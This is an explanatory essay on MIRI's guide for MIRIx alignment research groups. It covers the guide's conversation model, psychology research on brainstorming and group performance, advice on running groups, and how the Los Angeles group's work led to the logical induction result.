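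Maya asks Ines, "Do you mean it's wrong about this plan, or wrong about how often it's right?" Ines is now the transmitter and Maya is the receiver, while Tom listens.

Researchers at Berkeley had already analyzed a similar problem in 2016 as the "off-switch game". But if Tom had refuted Maya's first sentence, which was false, the three of them would not have found the condition under which her idea fails.

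### Waiting for a turn

Real conversations are less tidy than MIRI's model. Psychologists have studied what happens when people in a group have to wait to speak, as most people in MIRI's kind of conversation do, but they have not tested the model.

Much of this research concerns brainstorming. Alex Osborn, who popularized the method, claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared real groups with "nominal" ones, which are formed by pooling the ideas of people who worked alone and counting duplicates once. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of the experiments, only one of which used pairs. The other four experiments all used pairs and found no difference.

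Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find the cause. In the last, 60 psychology students in Tübingen were divided into groups of four and worked for 15 minutes on how to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some groups sat together and talked, and in others each student worked alone. The rest sat in separate rooms, each with a display of lights that showed who was speaking. In two of these conditions, students could speak only when nobody else was speaking, and in one of those they could also hear the others through earphones. In a third, they could ignore the lights.

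The groups that talked together averaged 56 different ideas. Students who had to wait for the lights averaged 38 per group of four if they could hear one another and 46 if they could not. Those who could ignore the lights averaged 103, and those who worked alone averaged 106. Each condition had only three groups, but the gap between waiting and not waiting was very large.

Psychologists call this effect "production blocking". Talk filled only 73% of the groups' sessions, so they had not run out of time. Being able to hear others made no significant difference, so listening does not seem to explain the effect either. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed that the delay between having an idea and saying it interferes with thinking of more, and tested this by simulating the delay for people at computer terminals. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming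 Groups: A Meta-Analytic Integration* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) also found that nominal groups did better, especially when groups were large and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them.

In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, real groups had to wait but did not have better ideas, with an average rated quality about the same as in nominal groups. Nominal groups had more ideas, so they also had more good ones, 13 against 3 when students expected individual assessment and 6 against 2 when they expected collective assessment.

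These tasks resemble only a small part of alignment theory. The students needed no preparation, and most of their ideas would have taken seconds to explain. Maya had one idea and needed Tom's help to work out what it was, so counting ideas would be a poor way to judge their conversation.

The results do apply to the start of a meeting, when members list their questions. Diehl and Stroebe advise people to develop ideas alone, then discuss and evaluate them as a group. A MIRIx group could have everyone write silently for five minutes before anyone goes to the whiteboard. Listeners should probably keep a notepad, since Diehl and Stroebe suspected that people can't develop new ideas while holding on to one until their turn.

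The better results for pairs also slightly support MIRI's preference for two speakers. But two speakers with two silent listeners differ from the pairs in those experiments, because the listeners wait even longer to speak than they would in an ordinary discussion. Four people with plenty of ideas would do better to split into two conversations.

### Knowing that criticism will come

Diehl and Stroebe also tested whether people hold ideas back when they expect others to judge them. In their second experiment, 36 psychology students worked alone. Some believed that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas, and others that a recording would be shown to other students in psychology classes. Students with no such audience averaged 63 ideas on how to improve life in the suburbs, compared with 31 for those who believed judges were rating them and 37 for those who expected their peers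 to watch. The drops were similar for the other three topics.

Other people's experience can be intimidating too. Diehl and Stroebe describe a 1969 experiment by Collaros and Anderson, who told some participants that everyone else in their group had done this kind of work before. These groups produced the fewest ideas, and participants who believed experts were present reported feeling more inhibited. A beginner who joins a group of doctoral students is in much the same position.

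This supports MIRI's rule that receivers should not criticize too early, but delaying criticism may not be enough. The students who expected their peers to watch a recording knew the judgment would come later, and they still produced far fewer ideas. Maya may also hold back if she knows that Tom is only waiting for her to finish before he criticizes.

The third experiment suggests a way to avoid this problem. Diehl and Stroebe told some of 64 students that judges and peers would evaluate their ideas. They also told some students that the researchers would assess them individually, and others that the researchers would assess the group. Among students who worked alone and expected individual assessment, the threat of evaluation cut the number of ideas per four people from 102 to 66. Among those who worked alone and expected group assessment, the number fell only from 82 to 78. Each average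 comes from two groups of four, so the exact numbers mean little, but the difference between the two kinds of assessment was statistically significant across the experiment.

If this carries over to research, the transmitter will find late criticism easier to take when the receiver has helped build the idea. By the time Tom criticized the claim, the numbers on the whiteboard were his, and the claim belonged to both of them. A receiver who only listens before objecting follows MIRI's timing but loses this advantage.

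### Does everyone need to speak equally?

MIRI's model seems to conflict with a well-known finding that groups do better when their members share speaking turns more equally. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports on 699 people in 192 groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation, then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor, which Woolley and colleagues called collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variation in their scores.

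Some of the groups wore electronic badges that recorded who spoke. Groups in which a few people took most of the turns tended to score lower on collective intelligence. The correlation between the score and the variance in speaking turns was −0.41, so the variance in turns accounted for about 17% of the variation in scores. The researchers didn't assign any groups to share turns equally, so unequal talk might be a symptom of a struggling group, in which one member may take over because the others are stuck.

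The number of women in a group and its members' social sensitivity also predicted the score. Woolley and colleagues measured social sensitivity with a test in which people infer what someone is thinking or feeling from a picture of the eyes. When they analyzed all three predictors together, the predictors had similar power, but only social sensitivity was statistically significant. According to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, the test predicts collective intelligence equally well for groups that work online. This is encouraging for MIRI's model, since a receiver has to work out what another person is thinking.

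In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) tried to reproduce these results with 85 university students in 29 groups. They recorded everyone with lapel microphones and counted speaking turns from the transcripts. Groups that shared turns less equally scored slightly higher, but the correlation of 0.19 was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.33). By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.52, which excludes the original study's correlation of −0.41.

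Rowe and colleagues' correlation for social sensitivity was not significant either, but at 0.27 it was almost identical to the 0.26 Woolley and colleagues had found. Rowe and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a correlation of about 0.5, so they had little chance of confirming one about half as large. Their study weakens the case for equal turns much more than the case for social sensitivity.

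Rowe and colleagues also describe two earlier challenges. Bates and Gupta found that members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups, so the conversation would account for much less. Graf-Drasch and colleagues found that a single collective intelligence factor applied only to well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles, and not to tasks that called for planning, creativity or decisions. The second challenge matters a good deal for MIRIx because alignment theory has very little structure.

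The closest task in the original research came from the second study by Woolley and colleagues, in which 152 groups did an architectural design exercise modeled on a complex research and development problem. A group's collective intelligence predicted how well it did, but its members' average intelligence did not. Even in this task, the researchers had chosen the problem and knew how to score the answer.

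Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, later combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, and how a group collaborated predicted it better than the group's composition or its members' skills. Rowe and colleagues object that the analysis covered only the team's own studies and left out published work by others, most of which had conflicting results. Even if the finding holds, collaboration involves much more than turn-taking, so groups have a reason to care about how they work together but not to give everyone the same number of turns.

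If equal turns help, a conversation that follows MIRI's model can still have them. Woolley and colleagues counted turns, not words, so a transmitter who talks for two minutes and a receiver who answers with one question have each had a turn. Listeners miss out only if they stay listeners all evening. MIRI lets people change roles but does not require it, and since a listener usually has to interrupt to take a larger role, confident members may get most of the turns.

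A commenter on MIRI's post, who worked with the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a group that studies consciousness, was pleased that MIRI had independently arrived at the same model of transmitters and receivers. QRI had found that groups work better when all participants communicate with one another about equally. It regularly scheduled conversations between each pair of members, often by video, and tried to make asking for one feel like a small request. The commenter thought this helped mainly because people could discover their blind spots and clear up misunderstandings.

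Four people form six pairs, and if two pairs talk at a time, everyone can speak with everyone else in three rounds. Six people form fifteen pairs and need five rounds. This is only one commenter's experience of one organization, but talking in pairs keeps MIRI's two-person conversation and leaves nobody in the audience. However, each pair loses the listener who might notice, as Ines did, what both speakers have missed.

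## Starting a group and keeping it alive

Maya, Tom and Ines's conversation depended on having three suitable people in the room. MIRI explains how to bring such people together in the guide's part on logistics, and how to keep them in the rest of the part on social dynamics. MIRI's warning that its models are "true in spirit but false in detail" applies to the conversation model and the advice on keeping people, but not to the logistical advice, which it offers as plain recommendations.

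### The first meetings

MIRI tells founders to find one or two other people, not three or more, and try doing research with them once or a few times. A pair or trio can agree on a direction and settle into a way of working, which is much harder with more people. They also choose a schedule that suits them. Meetings can be weekly, every other week or monthly, and last from an hour to a whole day. MIRI warns that finding a time that works for everyone may be impossible, and that changing the time for each meeting can sap people's motivation.

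Once the founders enjoy working together, they advertise a first "large" meeting, by which MIRI means three to six new people, and definitely not twenty or thirty. The group now has five to nine members. The founders show the newcomers the process that has been working for them, and everyone starts thinking and proving as soon as possible.

*The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (Freeman, 1972) describes how many groups in the women's liberation movement began as informal discussions in which women talked about their lives. They did this well, but most foundered when they took on more specific projects, because they were unwilling to change their structure to suit the new task. A MIRIx group that began with the easier task of reading papers, as MIRI (2014) had allowed when it launched the program, could have the same trouble when it turned to research. Freeman was writing about one political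 movement and gives no figures, so her essay is more useful for understanding how groups fail than for estimating how often.

At the first large meeting, the group formally elects a president. MIRI admits that the president often won't do much, but thinks it's extremely useful for one person to have the moral authority to set agendas, choose between good options and keep the group on track. The group might also elect a secretary, or someone to look after the room and the food.

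MIRI suggests that a group set its food budget by asking how much a 15% increase in its ability to think, its mood and its satisfaction would be worth. If six people meet for four hours and value their time at $20 an hour, the answer is $72, or $12 each. The 15% is illustrative, and MIRI does not claim to have measured the effect. In the comments on MIRI's post, the organizer of the Paris meetup agreed that $10 worth of chips was not enough for four hungry men between 7 and 9 p.m.

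### One afternoon

Suppose three founders have invited four newcomers. MIRI recommends splitting up when more than four people come, so the seven might form two pairs and a trio. The timetable below follows MIRI's cycle, with the guide's 45-minute conversations and ten-minute breaks. The other times are illustrative.

| Time | What the group does |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | Everyone adds questions, topics and confusions to a public list |
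| 2:10 | People propose conversations on topics that excite them, and the others choose which to join |
| 2:15 | The small groups talk for 45 minutes |
| 3:00 | Everyone comes back together and discusses what happened |
| 3:10 | Break |
| 3:20 | People add new questions to the list and choose again |
| 3:30 | The new groups talk for 45 minutes |
| 4:15 | Everyone discusses the second round |
| 4:25 | The group fixes the next date, and someone collects the questions people want to think about |
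| 4:35 | Dinner |

Someone who picks a dull topic is stuck with it for 45 minutes at most. Reporting back also mildly tests the work, because a pair that thought it had settled something must explain it to five people who did not hear the argument. People choose again after the break, so they take ideas from one small group to another. Freeman found that task groups of 10 or 15 people could succeed only if they consisted of smaller subgroups with overlapping members, so that everyone could easily find out what the others were doing.

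Forty-five minutes is short for a difficult proof, and a group in the middle of one would do better to skip the report. MIRI presents the cycle as only one possible structure and advises groups to vary their meetings with talks, papers and writing. It also suggests planning six months or a year of meetings around one area, with perhaps every third meeting on something else. A group could then return to a proof it had not finished in one afternoon.

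MIRI wants people to feel free to skip a meeting now and then, as long as the group's consistency is something like 70–90%. If each of seven members independently comes 90% of the time, all seven will be there at about 48% of meetings. At 70%, the figure falls to 8%, so a group of seven that met only when everyone could come would cancel more than half its meetings. MIRI advises founders to ask those who can't make the second meeting when they are free, and to give their schedules a little more weight when planning the third.

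People who miss meetings also need a way to catch up. MIRI recommends keeping minutes in a permanent place and suggests a shared document for questions and ideas. The commenter from QRI found a chat service such as Slack much more useful than shared documents, because people who had been away could see what had happened and the links felt less like homework.

### Letting people in

MIRI acknowledges that turning someone away after one or two meetings is awkward, but considers it more awkward to wreck the whole chapter out of shyness. It recommends a clear distinction between people who may come to a meeting and full members, and says known decision-makers should choose the members "by fiat", without having to justify or explain their choices. MIRI tells them to trust their instincts and not invite anyone who seems a poor match for the group's "vibe".

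The Field Guide also suggests interviews or multiple recommendations, because a formal process makes a rejection feel fairer. New members might sign a pledge, but only to rules the group is willing to enforce, such as coming to half of all meetings. Even when recruiting goes well, MIRI prefers that groups add people one or two at a time, so they can learn how the group works before the next ones arrive.

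Members' behavior depends on what the others tolerate. Suppose Tom keeps interrupting, and a newcomer asks him to stop. If nobody else speaks, the newcomer learns that interrupting is normal and objecting is not. MIRI therefore wants members to support the objector openly, so that someone following the rules never has to confront a rule-breaker alone. MIRI also encourages disagreement, but wants the group to decide in advance how to keep it polite, whether people may interrupt, and what ends a discussion.

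### The martial arts school

MIRI uses the example of a martial arts school to explain why members become committed. New students kick a target and yell when told to, and soon receive a belt and some status. As yellow belts, they may have to watch a few white belts and correct their form, and the white belts bow to them and call them "sir" or "ma'am". The demands and rewards keep growing together, until a black belt may become a paid instructor or found a new branch.

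In a MIRIx group, a newcomer might read a particular paper or give a ten-minute talk at the third meeting. Around the fifth, they might set the agenda and divide everyone into smaller groups. MIRI argues that this teaches people that they get more out of the group when they put more in, and that groups which ask little or nothing of their members get no loyalty. The full-time researcher who reviewed the guide singled this out as one of its less obvious points.

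Economists have a related argument for asking a lot of members. *Sacrifice and stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) treats religion as a "club good", which members enjoy more when others take part. Half-hearted members reduce its value for everyone else, so even perfectly rational members may benefit from rules that demand sacrifice. Iannaccone also applies the model to nonreligious groups, including fraternities and work groups. Applied to MIRIx, the argument would be that someone who comes mainly for dinner won't spend five hours preparing a talk.

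But MIRI's first demands are deliberately small, so they would keep few people out. Its method depends more on demands making members attached to the group, and the evidence for that effect is weak outside religion. Religious groups that demand more of their members tend to have more cooperation, but researchers have not found the same pattern in secular groups. American fraternities ask more of their members than social clubs do, but fraternity members do not seem to trust one another more. Demands could still help get members to turn up prepared, which is different from trusting one another.

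The comparison with martial arts also has a weakness. A student can see that an instructor kicks better, but a MIRIx member could earn status by attending regularly and running meetings well without being better at alignment theory, and beginners may then defer to that person's ideas. A group can reduce this risk by rewarding such members with responsibility for meetings while judging their research claims by the same standard as everyone else's.

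MIRI also asks for a structure that newcomers can see immediately, so that they can judge whether they fit in. The structure must also give them room to pursue their own interests later, or they will become frustrated and leave for somewhere better. A group can do both, for example by letting a student eventually help choose what newer students learn.

### More people in the field, but few in each group

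The iron cube was an argument for bringing many more people to the problem, yet MIRI tells each group to admit people slowly and reject some of them. The guide's best reply is that the field should grow by adding groups. Seventy people in one room could hardly hold a research conversation, but in ten groups of seven they could, and they would have ten lists of questions. One group becomes two in the way a martial arts school does, when a black belt founds a new branch.

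This works as long as people who don't join one group can join or start another. MIRI's program page lists 15 groups, each in a different city. Someone the Zagreb group turned away would have had to find a willing partner nearby and start another group, and the guide has no advice for that person.

"Vibe" is also a poor way to choose explorers. Freeman describes circles of friends who kept control of groups partly by recruiting people who "fit in", judging them more by background, personality and spare time than by competence. But she also thought a group with a specific task needed to be fairly homogeneous, because people with very different backgrounds would keep misunderstanding each other. That is a good reason for a MIRIx group to require enough shared mathematics to follow an argument, but a much weaker reason to require similar opinions or senses of humor. Founders who trust their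 instincts may not notice which of these they are selecting for.

### Power without explanations

MIRI rejects authority in research but lets organizers exclude people without giving reasons. It can reply that these are different kinds of authority, since the president may decide when to stop discussing a theorem but not whether it is true. MIRI asks groups to be consistent about what each person is in charge of, and says that members should give the power to exclude people only to someone whose judgment they would trust without an explanation.

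Freeman's essay supports part of this answer by arguing that no group is really without structure. If members refuse to decide who has power, a circle of friends will usually get it, and the others will find that power hard to challenge because it does not officially exist. She added that people with full-time jobs suffer most, since they have no time to make the right friends. If a group has an elected president and known decision-makers, members can at least see who has power.

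But Freeman also wanted people with authority to answer to those who chose them, and wanted tasks rotated and authority spread widely. MIRI's guide has no fixed terms and no way to remove a president. Most people at the election may have only just met, so a founder will nearly always win. Although the president cannot rule on a theorem, whoever chooses the members and sets the agenda strongly influences which theorems the group attempts. An organizer could also quietly exclude someone who keeps finding flaws in a favorite idea.

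A group can reasonably choose not to tell someone why it rejected them, since the explanation may hurt them and draw a volunteer into a long argument they have no time for. But these reasons don't justify keeping the explanation from other members. A group could elect its president every six months and let any full member ask privately why someone was turned away. This would take very little effort in a group of seven.

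### What the guide prepares groups for

Most of the advice above responds to a particular way in which a group can fail.

| What can go wrong | What MIRI recommends |
|---|---|
| Meetings are dull | Let people choose topics that excite them, vary the activities, and take breaks |
| Nobody can agree on a direction or a date | Have two or three founders settle both before inviting others |
| Someone is a bad fit | Treat visitors and members differently, and let known people decide |
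| Members lose interest or stop preparing | Ask more of them over time, and name the leaders of the next meeting in advance |
| Founders graduate or leave | Prepare younger students to take over, or recruit new members gradually |

MIRI discusses the last problem mainly for university groups, where everyone knows roughly when a student will graduate. MIRIx groups could also lose their best members by doing well, because one purpose of MIRIx was to find people for MIRI to hire. Freeman's advice that more than one person should be able to do every job would help in either case.

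The guide is much weaker on what a group needs from outside:

- It provides no regular feedback from experienced researchers. Members can attack one another's ideas and exchange minutes with other groups, but those groups may share their blind spots. The program sometimes supplied a MIRI researcher, though only for the first meeting. One of MIRI's sample rules, that discussions stay confidential unless the group agrees otherwise, would make outside criticism even rarer.
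- It does not discuss paid time. According to MIRI's announcement of the guide, the program helped with basic expenses. A group that meets for four hours every other week has 104 hours together in a year, about two and a half working weeks, and members must find any further time themselves. MIRI had begun paying a few productive participants by 2015, but the guide does not explain how anyone could become one of them.
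- It describes no route to publication. MIRI tells members to write up a concrete result properly, but not where to send it, how to find reviewers, or who should be an author when several people developed the idea at a whiteboard.

*Want to be in the reference class*, the MIRI newsletter that publicized the guide, also invited applications to MIRI's summer fellows program until 31 March. The guide doesn't mention the program, so a group that found the guide later would not have learned from it that MIRI offered this place to go next.

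## Los Angeles: the group that led to logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski started the first MIRIx group in Los Angeles in April 2014, almost five years before MIRI published the guide. In February 2016 Garrabrant had the central idea of logical induction, probably the best-known result connected with any MIRIx group. Most of the story comes from his account, *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, which gives dates. It is one person's memory, but MIRI's records and the published papers agree with it where they overlap.

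### Two people with the same problem

In June 2013 Garrabrant posted on LessWrong about how to combine different probabilities for the same event. He was thinking of an agent that gives two statements different probabilities and later learns they are logically equivalent. He then worked out a method in which the agent finds a set of statements whose probabilities should add up to 1 but don't, shifts those probabilities, and repeats this with other sets. He conjectured that the probabilities would converge, but did not prove it.

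In December 2013 he described the method to Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local LessWrong meetup. Demski thought it was either wrong or equivalent to a method he had published himself in 2012. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists Demski, then at the University of Southern California (USC), among eight participants at a July 2013 workshop that dealt partly with this earlier work. MIRI held another workshop on the subject in December. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* calls Demski's method the best previous proposal and gives a problem on which it fails.

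Garrabrant came to agree that Demski's method was better. He considers himself very lucky, because Demski was almost the only other person working on the problem. Reading the literature would have led him to Demski's paper sooner, but it would not have given him someone nearby to work with.

### Uncertainty about settled facts

The group worked on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic settles but the reasoner has not had time to prove or refute. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues illustrate it in *Logical Induction* (2016) with a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. You may be uncertain because the output depends on a coin toss you didn't see. But if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, you are uncertain only because you haven't done the calculation.

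Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. A sensible person who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π would say there is about a 10% chance that it is a 7. But probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a provable statement follows from any statement. You would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning requires you to be certain that it isn't.

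Philosophers and statisticians had known about this difficulty since at least 1950. Several proposed relaxing the rule until somebody proves the implication, but that leaves open what the probability should be in the meantime.

### Nine people and a dead end

Garrabrant reported on the group's first meeting in *Summary of the first SoCal FAI Workshop*. Nine people worked from 10:00 to 5:00. According to a participant who commented on the report, they divided their time about equally between Demski's method, how to repair a set of inconsistent probabilities, and how to get around Löb's theorem, which limits a formal system's ability to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

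The hosts discussed the repair problem for another seven hours. They had noticed that a list of probabilities can be treated as a point in space, with one coordinate for each statement. The consistent lists form a flat region of that space, like a plane in a room. So they could repair any inconsistent list, such as one that gives every statement a probability of 1/2, by moving to the nearest point in that region.

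Garrabrant spent most of the next day writing this up before he found that it did not work. His counterexample has three statements, exactly one of which is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1. If a reasoner begins with probabilities of 1, 1 and 0, the nearest three numbers that add up to 1 are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, but a probability cannot be negative.

A reader suggested restricting the search to points without negative numbers, for which a fast method exists. Garrabrant answered that the real problem has infinitely many statements, so the method might not apply. He had also wanted to reach the answer by a series of small local corrections and did not see how to do that with the restriction.

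He still counted the day as a success, mainly because people were excited about doing more. They set up an email list and agreed to meet every month. The commenter, who knew little mathematics, enjoyed it too, but wrote that the others never took a break and that this was a little frightening.

The pair eventually gave up Garrabrant's original method as well, because observing one fact could sometimes drastically lower the probability of another in a way they could not accept.

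### The Benford test

In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI to discuss logical uncertainty with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. At one point they discussed what probability to give the claim that a very late digit of a number is 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed that the Los Angeles group work on a new project, which he called the Benford test.

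The name comes from Benford's law, under which the leading digit in many collections of numbers is *d* with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). A leading 1 should appear about 30.1% of the time and a leading 9 about 4.6%. Powers of 3 provably follow the law in the long run. Of the first twenty (3, 9, 27 and so on), six begin with a 1.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) applies this to a sequence of enormous powers of 3, written 3↑ⁿ3. One arrow means exponentiation, and each further arrow means repeating the previous operation.

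| *n* | The number 3↑ⁿ3 | Does it begin with a 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3³ = 27 | No |
| 2 | 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987 | No |
| 3 | A tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes | Probably nobody will ever know |

Suppose someone wants a quick estimate of the probability that one of the later numbers begins with a 1. The first digit is already determined, but if nobody has a faster way to find it than the full computation, the only reasonable answer is about 30.1%. An algorithm passes the Benford test if its answers approach log₁₀2, or about 0.30103, as *n* grows.

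Anybody can pass the test by writing 0.30103 into the program. Garrabrant wanted an algorithm that would find the number on its own, and do the same for any similar sequence. The general version of the test covers sequences in which no sufficiently fast program can distinguish the pattern of true and false statements from tosses of a biased coin. If a fast program could pick out a subsequence in which 80% of the statements were true, then 30.1% would be a bad answer for those statements. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the leading digits of 3↑ⁿ3 contain no such pattern, but nobody has proved it.

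The group worked on the test for about six months, or about six meetings if it kept to its monthly schedule, and repeatedly failed to find anything that passed. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm, which he describes as "really hacky and ugly".

In the published version, the algorithm estimates a statement's probability from how often similar statements turned out to be true. Short programs pick out classes of statements, and the algorithm calculates how often earlier members of each class were true. It then tests a range of probabilities for the new statement, penalizing each one for being far from the frequency in a class. The penalty is larger if the class has many settled cases. Complicated classes carry less weight because they are easy to fit to a few cases after the fact.

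The algorithm is sensible but extremely slow. For the millionth statement, it considers only programs shorter than about 20 bits, which are far too short to describe anything interesting. Even so, the bound on its running time allows for 10²⁴ passes through each step that simulates another program.

### Coherence in the limit

Garrabrant expected writing up the algorithm to be a chore, so he asked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, for a summer job turning it into a paper. He became a contractor instead, and attended his first MIRI workshop in May 2015. While working on the paper, he noticed a further weakness in the algorithm. It was good at long sequences of statements, but the probability it gave a single statement might never settle.

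Demski's 2012 method had the opposite strengths. Given unlimited time, its probabilities settle on coherent values, which means that every provable statement gets 1 and every refutable statement gets 0. Coherence also requires that, for any statements A and B, the probability of A equals the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B".

Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement because it doesn't constrain the probabilities before the limit. A program could give 0 to every statement, search through all possible proofs, and change the 0 to 1 whenever it found one. It would eventually be right about everything that can be proved, but the probabilities it gave before finding a proof would be useless as guesses. A program could also assign probability 1 both to a slow calculation giving 0 and to it giving 1, until the calculation finishes.

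Garrabrant's next goal was one algorithm that did both. The 2015 paper ends with the open question of whether a machine can pass the general Benford test while its probabilities settle on coherent values.

In July 2015, at MIRI's first summer fellows program, Garrabrant defined an intermediate goal called inductive coherence. For example, a program might take longer and longer to run as its inputs grow, but always return 0, 1 or 2. For each input, exactly one of the three claims about the result is true. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) requires that the probabilities of these claims approach a total of 1 as the inputs grow, so the reasoner has to notice the pattern even though it can't run the program fast enough to see the results. Garrabrant had no algorithm that could do this, but a couple of months later Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's method could.

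By November Garrabrant had a much cleaner algorithm for the Benford test. It uses a collection of hypotheses, each of which may or may not assign probabilities on a given day. He started working for MIRI full time in December. In January 2016 he solved a harder version of the test, using a lemma that his colleague Jessica Taylor had proved for something else.

### The gambler

Garrabrant had the decisive idea in February 2016, while walking to work. He noticed that he could state both goals as a single condition about betting. Each probability becomes the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A gambler who starts with a finite amount of money sees the prices every day and can choose whether to bet. The prices are good if no such gambler's winnings can grow without limit.

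The table shows how a gambler could profit from several kinds of bad prices.

| What the prices do | What the gambler does | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0.50 for every statement in the Benford test | Sells one share of each | About 0.199 per share on average |
| Stay at 0.50 for "1 + 1 = 2" | Buys one share every day | 0.50 per share, once someone has proved the statement |
| Stay at 0.60 for each of two claims that cannot both be true | Sells one share of each | At least 0.20 per pair |
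| Keep swinging between 0.40 and 0.60 for one statement | Buys at 0.40 and sells at 0.60 | 0.20 per swing |

In the first row, the seller receives 0.50 for each share and pays out $1 about 30.1% of the time. The average profit per share is 0.50 − 0.30103, or about 0.199. A run of true statements could still ruin a seller who bets too much at once. The seller can avoid this by risking a fifth of its money each time and waiting for each statement to be settled before betting again. Selling at 0.50 is an even-money bet that the seller wins about 70% of the time. After 70 wins and 30 losses, $10 becomes 10 × 1.2⁷⁰ × 0.8³⁰, or about $4,300, and it can keep growing without limit.

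This gambler stops profiting only if the prices move to about 0.301, where buying and selling both earn nothing on average. A gambler can exploit any pattern that a fast program can find, so the prices must reflect such patterns too, which is the Benford test. The other three rows concern coherence: the prices of provable statements must end up at 1, the prices of related statements must fit together, and each price must eventually settle.

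It still wasn't obvious that such prices exist, because the gamblers react to them. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A gambler who buys whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells otherwise will then profit at any price. The program that did the opposite of its own prediction raised the same difficulty, and continuity solves it here too. If this gambler's orders change without jumps as the price changes, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

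Taylor was the first to point out that continuity would help. On the same day, she and Garrabrant showed that they could set prices that no continuous gambler could exploit. They also checked that continuous gamblers were enough to guarantee both of his goals. Garrabrant considers the main part of the work to have been finished at that point. They spent the next six months mostly cleaning up the theory, and for much of that time MIRI wasn't sure it wanted to publish.

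### What the 2016 paper proves

*Logical Induction*, which MIRI released in September 2016, defines the gambler precisely as a trader, a program that produces a trading strategy each day in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. Each day, the trader's holdings have a possible value for each outcome that the proofs so far have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these possible values never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) restate the definition of a logical inductor as a market in which no efficient trader with finite risk tolerance can earn unbounded profits.

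The main theorem is that, for any process that proves theorems, there is an algorithm whose prices satisfy this condition. Garrabrant and colleagues construct it by combining the traders into one large trader, which takes in more of them each day, and setting prices at which the large trader cannot profit.

They had collected 17 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to satisfy only two of them, that it is computable and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and proved that ten more follow. One of these is that it learns patterns before anyone has proved the individual cases. If a program always returns 0, 1 or 2, a logical inductor will come to expect one of those outputs for each new input, even if running the program on that input would take far longer than the time available.

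Ten properties follow from one condition, which is good evidence that the condition captures something about reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that it captures part of reasoning, and they concede that there is room to disagree about how well the algorithm achieves some of the properties. No algorithm could have all 17 properties, because some of them conflict. Will Sawin and Demski proved a result of this kind in 2013.

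The algorithm is computable, but its main limitation is that it is "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources and cannot choose which questions to work on. Most of its guarantees hold only eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes. The theorem guarantees that the price of a leading 1 will approach 0.301, but a logical inductor could give absurd prices for longer than anyone could run it. Logical induction describes what good reasoning under logical uncertainty would be, but nobody can use it as a forecasting tool.

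### What the group supplied, and what MIRI supplied

MIRIx deserves only part of the credit for logical induction. Garrabrant met Demski through the LessWrong meetup, and they had been working together for four months before the group began. The conversation about late digits, which seems to have led to the Benford test, took place at MIRI. Garrabrant had worked for MIRI for eleven months when the decisive idea came. Taylor supplied a lemma and the use of continuity there, and Fallenstein showed that inductive coherence was possible. Six people wrote the Benford paper, and Garrabrant was the only one of them among the five who wrote *Logical Induction*, which cites Demski.

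The group still made a real contribution. Garrabrant had not contacted MIRI before 2014, even to apply for a workshop, "because I was dumb", as he puts it. He framed the Benford test as a project for the group, and its members learned from months of failure what an answer would have to do. His attempt to make the ugly algorithm converge led him to the question that logical induction answered. Nobody can know whether he and Demski would have reached the same result as a pair without the group.

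The group also introduced other people to MIRI. Garrabrant's history does not list its members, but the Benford paper's author list is a reasonable guide. Two people on it, Evan Lloyd and Siddharth Bhaskar of UCLA, went to MIRI workshops in May and June 2015. Alex Mennen, the group's listed contact, attended one in July 2018. Demski took longer than Garrabrant to move to MIRI. The Benford paper lists him under both MIRI and USC, and MIRI still listed him under USC in November 2016, but as its own researcher a year later.

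The Los Angeles group had early access to outside help that the guide doesn't cover. Its founders got criticism from experienced researchers within months. One founder got paid time to finish the work, and MIRI published the result as a technical report. A group that followed all of the guide's advice but had no such contacts would be in a weaker position than this first group, which had no guide.

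### The founders and the guide

Demski posted the guide, and Garrabrant worked closely with him at MIRI, so their experience in Los Angeles probably influenced it. Some of the advice matches what they did. They began as a pair, worked on their own questions, invited a few others, and later kept the group on one problem for half a year. Other advice, especially the advice to take a short break every hour, looks more like a correction of their own practice.

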